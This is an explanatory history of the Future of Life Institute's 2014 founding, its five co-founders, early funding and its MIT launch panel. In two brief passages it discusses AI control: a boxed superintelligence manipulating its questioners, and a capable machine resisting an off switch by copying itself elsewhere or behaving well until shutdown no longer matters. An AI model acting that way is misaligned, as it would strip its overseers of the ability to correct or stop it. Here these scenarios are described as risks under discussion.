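# The founding of the Future of Life Institute in 2014 and its five co-founders

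## How the five founders came together in early 2014

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit organisation that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Five people started it in the Boston area in the first half of 2014: physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre; Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped build Skype; and doctoral students Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Volunteers ran it at first. FLI became better known for later work, such as its 2015 conference on AI in Puerto Rico and its March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training AI systems larger than GPT-4. FLI's *Our history* has entries for both.

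An existential risk, often shortened to "x-risk" in the field, is a risk of human extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. No such AI existed in 2014, when a program that played superb chess could do nothing else. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine more intelligent than people could design a still more intelligent machine, which could design another, and so on. If Good was right, this process, known as the intelligence explosion, might lead from human-level AI to superintelligence in little time, so people who take the idea seriously want the safety work done beforehand.

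### The older groups

Three organisations already worked on existential risk when the founders met, and FLI came to call them its sisters. At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which he had founded with money from James Martin, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*. FHI has since closed, and Anders Sandberg wrote what he called its epitaph in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Some of FHI's work was quite speculative. In a 2012 paper, Bostrom and his colleague Stuart Armstrong considered confining a superintelligence to a physical container and letting it only answer questions. It might still manipulate the people asking, and Armstrong has proposed time limits on the conversations, as he explained in Popular Science's 2018 profile of Tallinn, *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*

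The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley did technical research on what its theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called friendly AI, meaning AI that will not wipe people out in pursuit of whatever goal it has. Until 2013, MIRI was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at Cambridge in England, was the newest. Tallinn had founded it in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. Its researchers went on to study climate change, nuclear war and biological weapons as well as AI.

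Two of the groups were in England and one was in California. None had a base on the US East Coast, a gap that Krakovna pointed to in 2014. The founders wanted a hub there for people who cared about existential risk, close enough to Harvard and MIT to bring researchers from both into its discussions. But three of the five founders already studied or worked in the Boston area, so it is hard to tell how much the gap motivated them and how much they simply started where they were. When Tegmark told the story three years later, he did not mention the gap and began with his own worries.

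### From a book tour to a dinner in Santa Cruz

In January 2014 Tegmark, an MIT cosmologist, was on tour with his first book, *Our Mathematical Universe*. Nearly all of it was about physics, but one chapter was about a fear he had had since he learned of the nuclear arms race at fourteen, that technology was growing faster than the wisdom to manage it. *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017), a book on the future of AI, gives the fullest account of what followed. His New Year's resolution for 2014 was to stop complaining about anything unless he had thought seriously about what he could do about it. During the tour he and his wife, Chita-Tegmark, discussed starting some sort of nonprofit.

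Tegmark's interest was older than the resolution, which is perhaps a little too neat as a beginning. The Kurzweil Library's *Max Tegmark* (2013) lists his FHI talk "the future of life, a cosmic perspective", about what people must do to survive and flourish. He was therefore already using the phrase "future of life" seven months before anyone needed a name for an institute. He had also complained, in Edge's *Life As We Know It*, that people are too complacent about losing life on Earth. In January 2014 he seems to have decided to do something about it.

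A later account also misdates the resolution by a year. Wiblin and Harris (2022), introducing an interview with Tegmark on the 80,000 Hours podcast, date it to 1 January 2015 and credit it with leading to the Puerto Rico conference. That cannot be right, because the conference opened the next day, after months of preparation, and FLI had launched publicly the previous May. The date in Tegmark's own book fits this sequence of events.

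Chita-Tegmark was then a doctoral student at Boston University. By her husband's account, she was part of the project from the first conversation and was firm that the name should be positive and as unlike "Doom & Gloom Institute" as possible. Since Oxford already had a Future of Humanity Institute, the couple settled on Future of Life, which they also thought more inclusive.

During the tour, the two of them visited MIRI. Someone who met them there recalled the visit later in 2014, in a comment under Krakovna's announcement of FLI. According to the commenter, Tegmark said he was thinking of spending more time on existential risk and asked, "How can I help?" The commenter no longer remembered the answer, only that it was more modest than asking Tegmark to assemble a stellar advisory board and launch a new organisation. Tegmark doesn't mention the visit in the epilogue of *Life 3.0*. The comment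 is also a recollection, but it was written much sooner after the events than the book was, and it makes the plan look less settled. Tegmark may have been considering his own nonprofit while still being willing to help someone else's.

On 22 January the tour reached Santa Cruz, where Aguirre was a physicist at the University of California. He worked on the early universe, gravity and the foundations of quantum mechanics. He and Tegmark were old friends who had for years run another nonprofit together, the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi), which supports research on basic questions in physics. Over dinner the Tegmarks persuaded him to join them.

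FQXi probably mattered a good deal here. Two of the five founders had learned from it what running a small nonprofit involves and that they could work together. FLI reportedly described its placeholder website that spring as a sister site of FQXi's. The John Templeton Foundation funded FQXi, and one reader, who suspected the foundation of a religious agenda, asked whether it was funding FLI too. Krakovna did not name the foundation among FLI's seed funders.

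Aguirre described the founding much more coolly in 2025, when he told Daniel Filan, host of the AI-safety podcast AXRP, that he, Tegmark and a few others had started to think about transformative technologies and how to steer them in a better direction. He said that AI was only "starting to work a little bit" at the time, that AGI seemed decades or, to some people, centuries away, and that the whole subject was "pleasantly abstract".

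By Tegmark's account, he was in London the week after Santa Cruz, and Demis Hassabis showed him round DeepMind, the AI company Google had just bought for about $650 million. Tegmark came away with "a visceral feeling that success was a real possibility". Two days later he walked out of the Science Museum in tears, wondering whether people were making themselves obsolete.

The two men may have felt differently about it. But Tegmark was writing in 2017, at the end of a book about AI and on his way home from an AI conference that FLI had just organised, while Aguirre was looking back over more than a decade. Tegmark's epilogue is good evidence for who met whom and in what order, because it is specific and he was there. What the founders wrote in 2014 is better evidence than either man's memory of how much AI mattered to the group that January.

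### Tallinn and Krakovna

Between the DeepMind visit and the museum, Tegmark called Tallinn over Skype. Tallinn had been concerned with AI since before Tegmark began planning an institute. He had a degree in theoretical physics from the University of Tartu, with a thesis on crossing interstellar distances by warping space-time, according to the Faraday Institute's *Jaan Tallinn*. He told Edge that he also spent about a decade making computer games. He was then a founding engineer of the file-sharing program Kazaa and of Skype. eBay bought Skype in 2005, two years after its founding, and Tallinn sold his shares and began looking for something else to do.

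In 2007 Tallinn came across an online essay by Yudkowsky, "Staring into the Singularity", which predicted that superintelligence would end human civilisation in less than thirty years. Popular Science reports that he then wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's articles and blog posts, of which there were more than a thousand, sort them by date and format them for his phone. He spent most of a year reading them. Then he emailed Yudkowsky to say he agreed that preparing for AI that surpasses human intelligence was one of humanity's top tasks. In about 2009 they met at a Panera Bread café in Millbrae, California, and talked for four hours. Yudkowsky recalled that Tallinn "genuinely understood the underlying concepts and the details", which he found very rare.

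Afterwards Tallinn wrote the Singularity Institute a cheque for $5,000. He made an initial outlay of close to $200,000 for CSER before FLI was founded. By 2018 he had given MIRI more than $600,000 and FHI more than $310,000, though some of that money may have come after FLI's founding. He was by then supporting 11 organisations with different approaches to AI safety, in the hope that one of them might work.

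Tallinn agreed within an hour to help fund FLI. Tegmark presents this as a friend's leap of faith, and no doubt it partly was, but it was also in character for Tallinn, who had already paid for work at other groups and helped to found one. He could instead have given the same money to groups he already knew. Of the five founders, he also had the strongest ties to the older organisations, which probably helped FLI because it wanted to be a sister organisation to them.

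Tegmark felt the team needed one more person, someone to lead a group of young volunteers. He calls Krakovna "the logical choice". She was a doctoral student at Harvard whose work combined statistics and machine learning, and she had won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. She had also started the Citadel, a shared house where about twelve young people lived who hoped to make their own lives and the world more rational.

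In the Future of Life Institute's *Victoria Krakovna* (the spelling she later used), she says that she got involved in the rationality community during graduate school. The community is a loose network of people, many of them readers of Yudkowsky, who try to reason more carefully and act on the results. She became convinced there that the long-term future and AI safety were important, which led her to co-found FLI. Yudkowsky therefore influenced the group in two ways, through Tallinn's year of reading and through Krakovna's involvement in the rationality community. Tegmark and Aguirre came from academic physics. This mix of backgrounds was useful for a project that hoped to interest both professors and volunteers.

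The Tegmarks invited Krakovna to dinner at their home and described the plan. According to Tegmark, FLI was formed before they had finished the sushi.

### February, March or May?

Tegmark gives no date for the dinner with Krakovna that completed the team, but his account suggests it took place in the first week of February 2014. The Santa Cruz dinner was on Wednesday, 22 January, and the London trip came the following week. The museum visit was two days after the DeepMind visit, and Krakovna came to dinner five days after the museum visit.

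Almost nobody dates the founding to February. An old version of Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* article gives March, which probably refers to the first meeting of a wider group. An earlier version of FLI's *About us* page also listed the founding in the same entry as a "first informal gathering of board members and volunteers". The order of events supports a date around March. Tegmark writes that FLI's first project, a newspaper article on AI, grew out of regular brainstorming meetings at his house. The article appeared in April and named FLI, so the meetings must have begun earlier. Readers who looked into the article's origins found a new organisation founded by Tegmark and four others, a month before FLI presented itself to the public.

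A photograph in *Life 3.0* shows all five founders celebrating FLI's incorporation at another sushi meal on 23 May 2014, though the paperwork may have gone through some days earlier. FLI held its launch event, a public panel at MIT, on 24 May.

FLI now dates its founding from its launch. Its current *About us* page no longer mentions the informal gathering and links to a separate timeline, where the founding and the launch event share a single entry for May 2014. *Happy Birthday FLI*, published on 25 May 2015, marked the first anniversary of the launch a day late. Krakovna's announcement, written after the panel, also began "As of May 2014". She was referring to the point when FLI was ready for strangers to join, more than three months after the founders had started work.

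FLI was therefore founded in May 2014 as an incorporated, public organisation, though March 2014 is a fair date for the working group. The sources agree on the five founders. Krakovna named the same people in 2014 that Tegmark named in 2017, and FLI's first tax filing, for the year ending December 2014, lists all five as unpaid officers or directors. The filing is available through ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*.

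The same filing helps show that FLI was never part of MIT, though people often think it was. FLI incorporated separately, filed its own tax returns and had its own board, and its early brainstorming meetings took place in the Tegmarks' house. The MIRI commenter loosely described it as a new organisation "at MIT", understandably, since Tegmark, who ran it, was an MIT professor and the launch was in an MIT auditorium.

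## Setting the mission, sharing the work and finding the first money

### The mission statement

FLI's first mission statement was a single sentence that mentioned neither AI nor extinction. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014), a news item from the week after the launch, gives it in full, so the wording dates from the founding. It is not clear which of the founders drafted it.

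The sentence begins with a promise to "catalyze and support research and initiatives". An organisation can catalyse other people's research by introducing scientists to each other, or support it with money, without employing any researchers itself. "Initiatives" is vaguer and could include conferences, campaigns and other practical projects.

The research and initiatives were meant to serve two purposes, "safeguarding life" and "developing optimistic visions of the future". The first includes preventing human extinction but also, for example, protecting other species. CSER had put existential risk in its name, while FLI's founders chose to pair safety with something to hope for. The statement seems to follow the same thinking that led Chita-Tegmark to want a positive name.

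The visions were to include "positive ways for humanity to steer its own course", in view of "new technologies and challenges". A new technology could be AI, synthetic biology or something not yet invented, and a challenge could be almost anything. The wording was so broad that a stranger could not tell what FLI would do first or what it would turn down. But the breadth also meant that a geneticist or an economist could join without first accepting any particular view about AI.

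Krakovna was more direct when she announced FLI to the online rationality community in June 2014. She called it an existential risk organisation in her first sentence and used the abbreviation "x-risk" throughout. One reader objected that the abbreviation sounded childish and trivialised a serious subject. The founders probably expected a similar reaction from a general audience, which may be why the mission statement avoids the field's vocabulary.

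FLI has since replaced the sentence. According to FLI's *Our mission*, the institute now exists to steer powerful technology so that it benefits life and avoids "extreme large-scale risks". The new sentence doesn't mention AI or extinction either, but the surrounding text does. On its *About us* page, FLI names AI, biotechnology and nuclear technology, and warns that managing them badly could push humanity to the brink of extinction.

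In its 2014 statement, FLI described humanity as steering its own course, with FLI helping. FLI now describes steering technology as its own job and lists policy development and advocacy first among its activities, whereas the 2014 statement did not mention policy or governments. The optimism remains but is less prominent, with "envisioning positive futures" now listed as part of FLI's outreach and education. FLI still defines its scope as broadly as its mission requires, but names advanced AI, military AI, nuclear war and "new pro-social platforms" as its present priorities.

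FLI probably kept the old wording for at least two years, because the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and nonprofits that was just getting started in late 2016, used it in its profile of FLI. In a note since added beneath its launch announcement, *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014), FLI calls itself "the world's oldest and largest AI think tank". The 2014 mission did not suggest that description. "Oldest" is also doubtful, since MIRI was working on AI years before FLI existed.

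### Outreach or research

The mission statement left open whether FLI would do research itself. A reader commenting on Krakovna's announcement asked how FLI differed from FHI, CSER and MIRI. She replied that MIRI was concentrating on technical research and had just announced that it was leaving public outreach and strategic research to the other three. (Strategic research here means studying how AI might develop and how people should prepare for it.) She said FLI focused less on research and more on outreach than FHI and CSER did. She thought its volunteers, academic connections and location made it well placed for outreach.

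Krakovna was relying on MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), published on 11 June, which supports her on outreach but attaches a condition to research. MIRI planned to leave most of its outreach to FHI, CSER, FLI, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and a few others. It planned to leave most strategic research to FHI, and to CSER and FLI only "if they hire researchers". FLI had not hired any, so the plan gave it a role in outreach but not yet in strategic research.

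MIRI had started to withdraw from outreach before FLI existed. MIRI (2013) explained that more outreach might not achieve much, and that FHI and CSER had the prestige of elite universities, which MIRI could not match. FLI had some of the same advantage through Tegmark, who worked at MIT. It was legally separate from the university, but MIRI's 2014 plan calls it "FLI at MIT".

MIRI thought outreach was already working. It reported that AI researchers had heard the case for concern and were beginning to ask what the technical research agenda was and what their students could do about it. MIRI gave much of the credit to FHI, CSER and FLI, and to Russell's conversations at AI conferences. But MIRI was also justifying its own move into technical research and preparing to raise money for it. The plan also came out only eighteen days after FLI's launch, so FLI cannot have contributed very much by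 then.

In a review written after the end of 2014, MIRI credited CSER and FLI with "substantial outreach" during the year, along with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and public statements by the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. FLI's share is difficult to separate from the rest, particularly because Hawking was on its advisory board. MIRI also admitted that the groups had divided the work less neatly than its summary suggested, since FHI did some technical research and MIRI still did some outreach.

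The reader who challenged Krakovna most directly was worried about FLI's independence. This commenter wrote that if FLI did no research, it seemed only to promote the conclusions of other existential-risk organisations. The commenter added that there were now four such groups with strong connections to each other, and that there ought to be some debate between them. Krakovna asked what they might disagree about. The commenter replied that intelligent people who thought about AI risk were unlikely to reach exactly MIRI's conclusions, and asked whether FLI would work with people who disagreed with MIRI on something significant. Krakovna did not answer in the thread.

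The question was fair, because Tallinn and Krakovna had both come to AI safety through the circles around Yudkowsky, and an outreach organisation with no researchers of its own has few ways to find mistakes in what it passes on. But not all the local scientists at FLI's meetings came from these circles, and the mission statement did not tie FLI to MIRI's views.

Another commenter was more encouraging and suggested that FLI could pursue lines of research parallel to MIRI's, since MIRI had chosen a promising but narrow path. Krakovna replied that FLI, as a young organisation, was trying not to narrow its scope too early. She said it was emphasising outreach for the moment but was also interested in strategic questions that might complement MIRI's technical work.

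She gave her fullest answer to the worry about independence two and a half years later, in the podcast *FLI 2016* (Future of Life Institute, 2016). She said she believed in a "portfolio approach" to AI safety, with many teams making different assumptions in the hope that some of them would be right. By then FLI was giving out research grants and could fund some of these teams, which it could not do in June 2014.

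FLI's wide scope also included some areas it did not yet know well. When someone asked which organisation was the most effective to support against risks from artificial biology, Krakovna said no single one came to mind, but she had a long list of candidates and invited suggestions.

### Who did what

The 2014 tax filing on ProPublica lists Tegmark as president, Chita-Tegmark as treasurer, Krakovna as secretary, and Aguirre and Tallinn as directors with no other office. These titles satisfy the law but don't necessarily show who did the work. What the founders wrote at the time is the best evidence of that.

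Tegmark's role is the most certain. Krakovna, a colleague, wrote publicly in June 2014 that he was spearheading FLI and had assembled the advisory board. Because she wrote this while the work was under way, it is better evidence than his own later account would be. His position as president is consistent with her description.

FLI later stated that Krakovna coordinated the volunteers who first ran the institute. This fits her 2014 announcement, in which she asked people near Boston to contact her personally, and Tegmark's recollection of why he wanted her on the team. She also answered most of the questions that the online community put to FLI. In a later FLI profile, she says that organising the institute's events let her meet AI researchers and influenced her doctoral work, which moved towards machine learning. She had handed over the coordinating role by the end of 2016, when FLI's podcast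 introduced David Stanley as project and volunteer coordinator.

Tallinn clearly provided seed funding, since Krakovna thanked him for it in the announcement. He very likely also linked FLI to the older groups, though this is partly an inference. CSER reported FLI's launch as news about its own founder, and Tallinn was one of three donors who put up $200,000 in matching funds for MIRI's summer appeal that year. What he did for FLI from week to week is much less clear.

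The evidence is thinnest for Aguirre and Chita-Tegmark. At the launch, he set out the institute's purpose and she invited the public to take part, but this covers only one evening. Aguirre was a professor in California, so he probably attended few of the Boston meetings in person. The meetings took place in Chita-Tegmark's home, so she may well have done more than the surviving documents show. Every filing up to 2022 lists her as treasurer, according to ProPublica. In the 2016 podcast, she talked about her interest, as a psychologist, in how new technologies change people and how human biases cloud judgement about those technologies.

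The five founders still make up the board. FLI's *Our people* lists Tegmark as founder and chair and Aguirre as president and chief executive. Chita-Tegmark is board secretary, and Tallinn and Krakovna are members.

### How the volunteers worked

The organisation centred on brainstorming meetings, where local scientists, other researchers and members of the rationality community discussed current projects and ideas for new ones. Smaller groups then met separately to work on particular projects. Krakovna valued the mix of people because it brought in different skills and ideas.

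In June 2014 she mentioned two projects of very different ambition. One was to improve Wikipedia's coverage of existential risk, which a few volunteers could do in their evenings. The other was to bring AI researchers together to develop safety guidelines and make AI safety more mainstream. This second project was an early step towards the Puerto Rico conference, and it required money and the trust of people who had never heard of FLI.

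People outside Boston had less to do at first. One reader noticed that the "Get Involved" page on FLI's website asked only for donations, and found this odd for a group that called itself grassroots. Krakovna agreed, and FLI added volunteering to the page. She said a few people were already helping remotely, and she invited others to send proposals for projects, talks, collaborations or research questions to an "idea bank". She warned that FLI could work on only a fraction of them.

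FLI's *Past Volunteers* lists eleven names without dates, so it is unclear how many of them were volunteering in 2014. FLI and its sister organisation MIRI drew on some of the same people. MIRI contracted Jesse Galef, one of the listed volunteers, to help organise its workshops in the summer of 2015.

FLI's 2014 filing on ProPublica supports Krakovna's statement that volunteers did all the work. FLI spent a total of $22,410 that year, too little to employ one full-time professional for a year. It also reported no salaries, but that is weak evidence on its own, because FLI went on reporting none until 2021, although by 2016 it had people with titles such as director of media and communications. It may have paid them in some other way.

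### The advisory board

FLI had a scientific advisory board as well as its five founders. The advisers lent the institute their expertise and names but did not run it. Besides Hawking and Russell, they included the Harvard geneticist George Church and the MIT physicist Frank Wilczek, who had won a Nobel Prize in 2004. The actors Alan Alda and Morgan Freeman were also on the board.

Krakovna wrote that the board was "not just for prestige". She said that the members who lived nearby came to FLI's meetings and that some of the others, whom she did not name, took part in projects remotely. But prestige was part of the board's value. When MIRI explained why FHI, CSER and FLI had succeeded in reaching the public, it pointed to their university affiliations and "impressive advisory boards".

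One of the first questions under the announcement was why Freeman was on a *scientific* advisory board. Another reader guessed that FLI had only one board and had named it after the majority, since all but two of its members were scientists. Krakovna answered that Freeman was an experienced science communicator and could advise FLI on outreach. The same reasoning applies to Alda, who had worked on the television series *Scientific American Frontiers*. Tegmark introduced him in the launch announcement as both an actor and a science communicator.

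This is a reasonable answer for an organisation that had chosen outreach over research, but it does not really justify the word "scientific". FLI could have avoided the question by calling the group an advisory board. Someone else asked how FLI had got the two actors. Krakovna said that both cared about science and the future, and that Tegmark already knew them.

Through personal connections, the older groups and FLI also shared some advisers. Church, for example, advised both FLI and CSER. By 2015 FHI's Bostrom was on FLI's board along with Musk, according to the University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015). These ties probably made cooperation easier, but they also give some support to the commenter who wanted more debate between the groups.

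An older version of FLI's *About us* page named the scientific advisory board as one of the institute's three parts, along with the core team and the board. The current version refers only to "external advisors".

### The first money

Krakovna named two seed funders in 2014: Tallinn and Matt Wage, a young trader who gave away a large part of his income. She did not say how much either had given.

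FLI received $201,329 in 2014, all of it from contributions. This total may be larger than the seed funding, because it covers the whole period up to the end of the year and may include gifts from other people after the launch. ProPublica's summary does not break the sum down by donor. MIRI raised about $1.24 million in 2014, about six times as much.

FLI spent about a ninth of what it received and finished the year with $178,919. It could spend so little because it had free labour and no office staff. The founders may also have been saving for the Puerto Rico conference, which opened on the second day of the next tax year, but the filing does not show whether they were.

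Since Tallinn was both a funder and a director, some of the first money came from inside the organisation. This is fairly common in a new nonprofit, and it meant the founders did not have to persuade an outside foundation before they had done anything. It may also have given him influence that the other directors did not have. FLI's *Finances* now acknowledges Tallinn's past donations and explains that all five directors share in decisions and follow the same conflict-of-interest policy.

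Musk almost certainly did not fund FLI's founding, although some later profiles say he did. Krakovna did not include him among the seed funders. According to the University of Georgia's newsletter, he donated $10 million after a talk he gave at MIT in the autumn of 2014, months after the launch, and FLI's income for that year is far too small to include that donation. The mistake is easy to make because FLI calls Musk's gift "seed funding", but the gift was seed money for a programme of AI safety research grants, and FLI dates it to shortly after the founding. Musk could have made a smaller donation in 2014 that does not appear in the public figures, but nothing written that spring suggests that he did.

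## The public launch at MIT on 24 May 2014

FLI introduced itself to the public on the Saturday evening of Memorial Day weekend with a panel discussion in MIT's auditorium 10-250. The actor Alan Alda moderated the panel, which was called "The Future of Technology: Benefits and Risks". A public discussion suited a group that had chosen outreach over research. FLI later put a video and transcript online.

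Susan Hockfield, a neuroscientist and MIT's president until 2012, welcomed the audience. Four of the five founders, Tegmark, Krakovna, Aguirre and Chita-Tegmark, opened the evening. Aguirre explained the institute's purpose, and Chita-Tegmark asked the public to get involved. Tallinn, the fifth founder, sat on the panel instead.

### Justin Bieber and Vasili Arkhipov

Tegmark showed a slide of the pop singer Justin Bieber beside Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer. Most people would recognise only Bieber, although Arkhipov may have prevented a nuclear war. Tegmark's point was that people give their attention to the wrong things.

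The story comes from the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 27 October 1962, US destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped signal charges to force it to the surface. The submarine carried one nuclear torpedo. In the popular version, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, and the political officer thought war had begun and wanted to fire the torpedo, but Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, refused. Thomas Blanton directed the National Security Archive, a US organisation that publishes declassified documents. In 2002 he summed up the story as "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", a line quoted in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*.

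Tegmark credited Arkhipov with doing this "single handedly", which goes further than the evidence. The best-known account, by Vadim Orlov, who was aboard, appears in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). Orlov remembered the captain, Savitsky, shouting that they would blast the Americans and die doing it. In his account, Savitsky then calmed down, consulted both Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

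Even the order to prepare the torpedo is in some doubt. The National Security Archive calls Orlov's description of it "controversial". But Peace News compared his account with those of two other Soviet officers and found that in all three, Savitsky gave the order and then changed his mind. If Savitsky also needed the consent of the other two senior officers to fire, Arkhipov could have stopped the launch alone, but so could Maslennikov. Peace News still thought Arkhipov probably had an important part in changing the captain's mind.

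Arkhipov played down both his role and how close Savitsky came to firing. In a 1997 talk in Moscow, included in material from the National Security Archive, he described a different danger after the submarine had surfaced. A US plane turned on searchlights that blinded the men on the bridge. Arkhipov said the captain could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and once they were under water nobody would have stopped to ask whether the plane was shooting at the submarine or around it. The Archive takes his account as implicit confirmation that the captain could have used the torpedo that night.

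These details make Arkhipov less of a lone hero, but they barely weaken Tegmark's argument. If a dazzled captain could have started a nuclear war by mistake, people should probably know more about it than they do. A better objection is that fame is a poor measure of how seriously a society takes a danger. Governments worked hard to avoid nuclear war while hardly anyone had heard of Arkhipov. People who prevent disasters also tend to stay obscure, because the disasters never happen. FLI later gave its Future of Life Award to Arkhipov, who had died in 1998.

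### What the panellists argued

Before the event, FLI assigned two panellists to biology, one to the economy and two to AI, according to its description of the event. pgEd, the genetics education project that Ting Wu directed, copied that description in its listing, *The Future of Technology* (2014). Nuclear weapons were not among the subjects, so Tegmark's slide was the main reminder of the danger that had worried him since he was fourteen.

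George Church spoke about synthetic biology, the design and construction of living things with new genetic instructions. He was helping to create the field, having started the Personal Genome Project and invented machines for making DNA. He wanted engineers to build safeguards into the organisms themselves. For example, they could make a microbe depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, so that it dies if it escapes from the laboratory. This works even if somebody is careless, but a mutation might free the microbe from its dependence, and a person could deliberately leave the safeguard out.

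Wu, a genetics professor at Harvard, was concerned with what the public understands about personal genetics, meaning what people can learn from their own DNA and what they then do with it. Although this subject is quite far from existential risk, her concern was close to FLI's plans for outreach, since people who don't understand a technology cannot have much say in how others use it.

Andrew McAfee, who studied the digital economy at MIT, talked about automation and wages. In their recent book *The Second Machine Age*, he and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson had argued that digital technology makes a society richer overall but can leave many workers no better off. A company that replaces clerks with software produces more at lower cost, and the gains go to its owners, its customers and the people whose skills the software makes more valuable. The clerks may have to take worse-paid jobs. This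 can happen without human-level AI. McAfee's subject was probably the easiest for the audience to connect with their own lives.

Frank Wilczek's subject was military AI, which Tegmark billed as "near-term AI and autonomous weapons". Autonomous weapons can choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack, and they don't need to be cleverer than people to be dangerous. Whatever Arkhipov did aboard B-59, it depended on there being officers who could hesitate and talk to each other, which isn't possible with a weapon that fires as soon as its sensors indicate an attack.

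Tallinn had the most speculative subject, long-term AI. He argued that human-level AI would not be safe by default, so its makers would have to work out how to make it safe. A machine can be very good at reaching a goal that people would not want it to reach.

Tallinn said that Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which are many people's first answer to this, do not help. In Asimov's science fiction, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. The usual reason for rejecting the laws is that they are written in ordinary language, and nobody knows how to turn a word such as "harm" into something a machine can reliably follow. Surgery, for example, injures people to help them. A robot that could not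 allow harm through inaction might have to stop people from smoking or driving. Asimov based many of his plots on the ways the laws go wrong.

Tallinn also used the example of a thermostat, which keeps a room at a set temperature without understanding what a room is or caring whether anyone in it is comfortable. If someone sets it to 50 degrees, it will heat the room towards 50 degrees. The example is useful for a general audience because it separates having a goal from having feelings or bad intentions, which films about robots usually treat as the same thing. But a thermostat is harmless, and the comparison doesn't show how likely anyone is to build a powerful machine with a badly chosen goal.

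### Off switches and altruism

The panel disagreed about whether an off switch could stop a badly behaved machine that was cleverer than its makers. A machine with almost any goal will usually fail to reach it if somebody switches the machine off first. A machine that plans well enough may therefore act to prevent this, even though nobody gave it an instinct for survival. It could copy itself elsewhere, or behave well until the switch no longer matters.

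Church preferred to instil altruism in the machine, because a machine that cared about people would not need anyone to restrain it. This differs from the safeguard he wanted in biology, where microbes would depend on a nutrient and could not look for a way round that dependence. But altruism has the same problem as Asimov's laws. Somebody has to specify what it means to care about people, and a small mistake might be hard to notice until the machine is powerful, which is when its makers would want an off switch.

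The two ideas may be compatible. Stuart Russell, who was on FLI's advisory board but not on the panel, later worked with colleagues on one way to combine them. They considered a machine that tries to do what a person wants but is uncertain what that is. If the person reaches for the off switch, this is evidence that the machine is doing something wrong, so the machine has a reason to let the person turn it off. The result depends on the machine remaining uncertain and on the person being a reasonably good judge. It doesn't solve the problem Tallinn raised, but it suggests that an off switch is more promising if the machine has the right kind of goal.

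### Who should decide?

McAfee warned against a "technology politburo", a small group that, like the committee at the top of the Soviet Communist Party, would decide for everyone else, in this case which technologies they may have. Such a group would have to judge inventions before anyone knew what they were good for, and might well block useful ones. Alda, by contrast, was uneasy about leaving scientists to police themselves, since the people who best understand a technology often have the most to gain from continuing to develop it.

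Both worries seem reasonable, and there are many possible compromises between them. Biologists tried one in 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. The US government issued its own guidelines the following year, so scientists started the process but did not make the final decision. It may be harder to do the same for AI, where much of the work is done by competing companies.

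FLI did not take a side at the launch. Its early plan to bring AI researchers together to write safety guidelines was closer to self-policing, although outsiders would at least have been present.

### "Chicken Little"

Alda also raised the objection that many in the audience probably had in mind. He asked whether the people on the stage were behaving like Chicken Little, the bird in the folk tale who decides that the sky is falling and frightens the other animals.

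Tallinn answered that people should judge the argument, not the people making it. He is right that an argument does not become false because an alarmist repeats it. But most listeners cannot check a claim about future AI and have to rely partly on who believes it. The panel was weak on this point because none of the five panelists did AI research for a living. Wilczek was a physicist, and Tallinn was a programmer and investor. Among the founders, Krakovna came closest, as she was studying machine learning. Russell would have been more credible on this point than anyone on the panel.

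Wilczek compared the work to insurance. People insure their houses without expecting them to burn down, because a small premium is worth paying to protect against a very large loss. If a $300,000 house has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being destroyed each year, the expected loss is $300 a year, and a cautious owner might pay somewhat more than that for insurance. This is a better answer to Alda, because the work can be worth doing even if disaster is unlikely, as long as the chance is large enough to matter.

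The comparison with insurance is imperfect because insurers can set a premium from records of thousands of fires, and no such records exist for superintelligence. Insurance also pays for a new house after a fire, but nobody could compensate humanity for its extinction, so safety research is more like fitting smoke alarms. Wilczek's reply therefore supports doing some work on the risk, but we cannot tell from it how much to do, or whether the available work would reduce the risk at all.

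### Questions from the audience

The audience raised human survival and whether sentient machines, meaning machines that can feel, should have rights. The question of rights shifted the evening's concern from the harm machines might cause to the obligations people might have toward them. Unlike turning off a thermostat, turning off a machine that can suffer or has an interest in continuing might wrong it.

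Whether a machine is dangerous is a separate question from whether it is sentient. FLI was still addressing the subject of sentience in June 2026, when it published "Should AIs be people too?", an essay that starts from the legal personhood of the Dutch East India Company.

### How well it worked as a launch

A newcomer in the audience would have learned that some eminent people took the risks of technology seriously and that FLI wanted help, but not what FLI planned to do next. The founders presented no programme or budget and asked no government to adopt a policy. This was probably sensible, since such a small organisation could not have promised much. By contrast, in September 2026 FLI co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials called for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons, Wilczek's subject at the launch.

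The launch covered such a wide range of topics that someone who came because of an interest in wages or genetic testing might have gone home without realising that the organisers were especially concerned about human extinction. The two older groups that announced the event were clearer about this concern. Beforehand, the Future of Humanity Institute called it an "opening event" and described FLI as dedicated to "responsible innovation and the reduction of existential risk". A week afterwards, CSER said that FLI could become an important voice for reducing existential risk.

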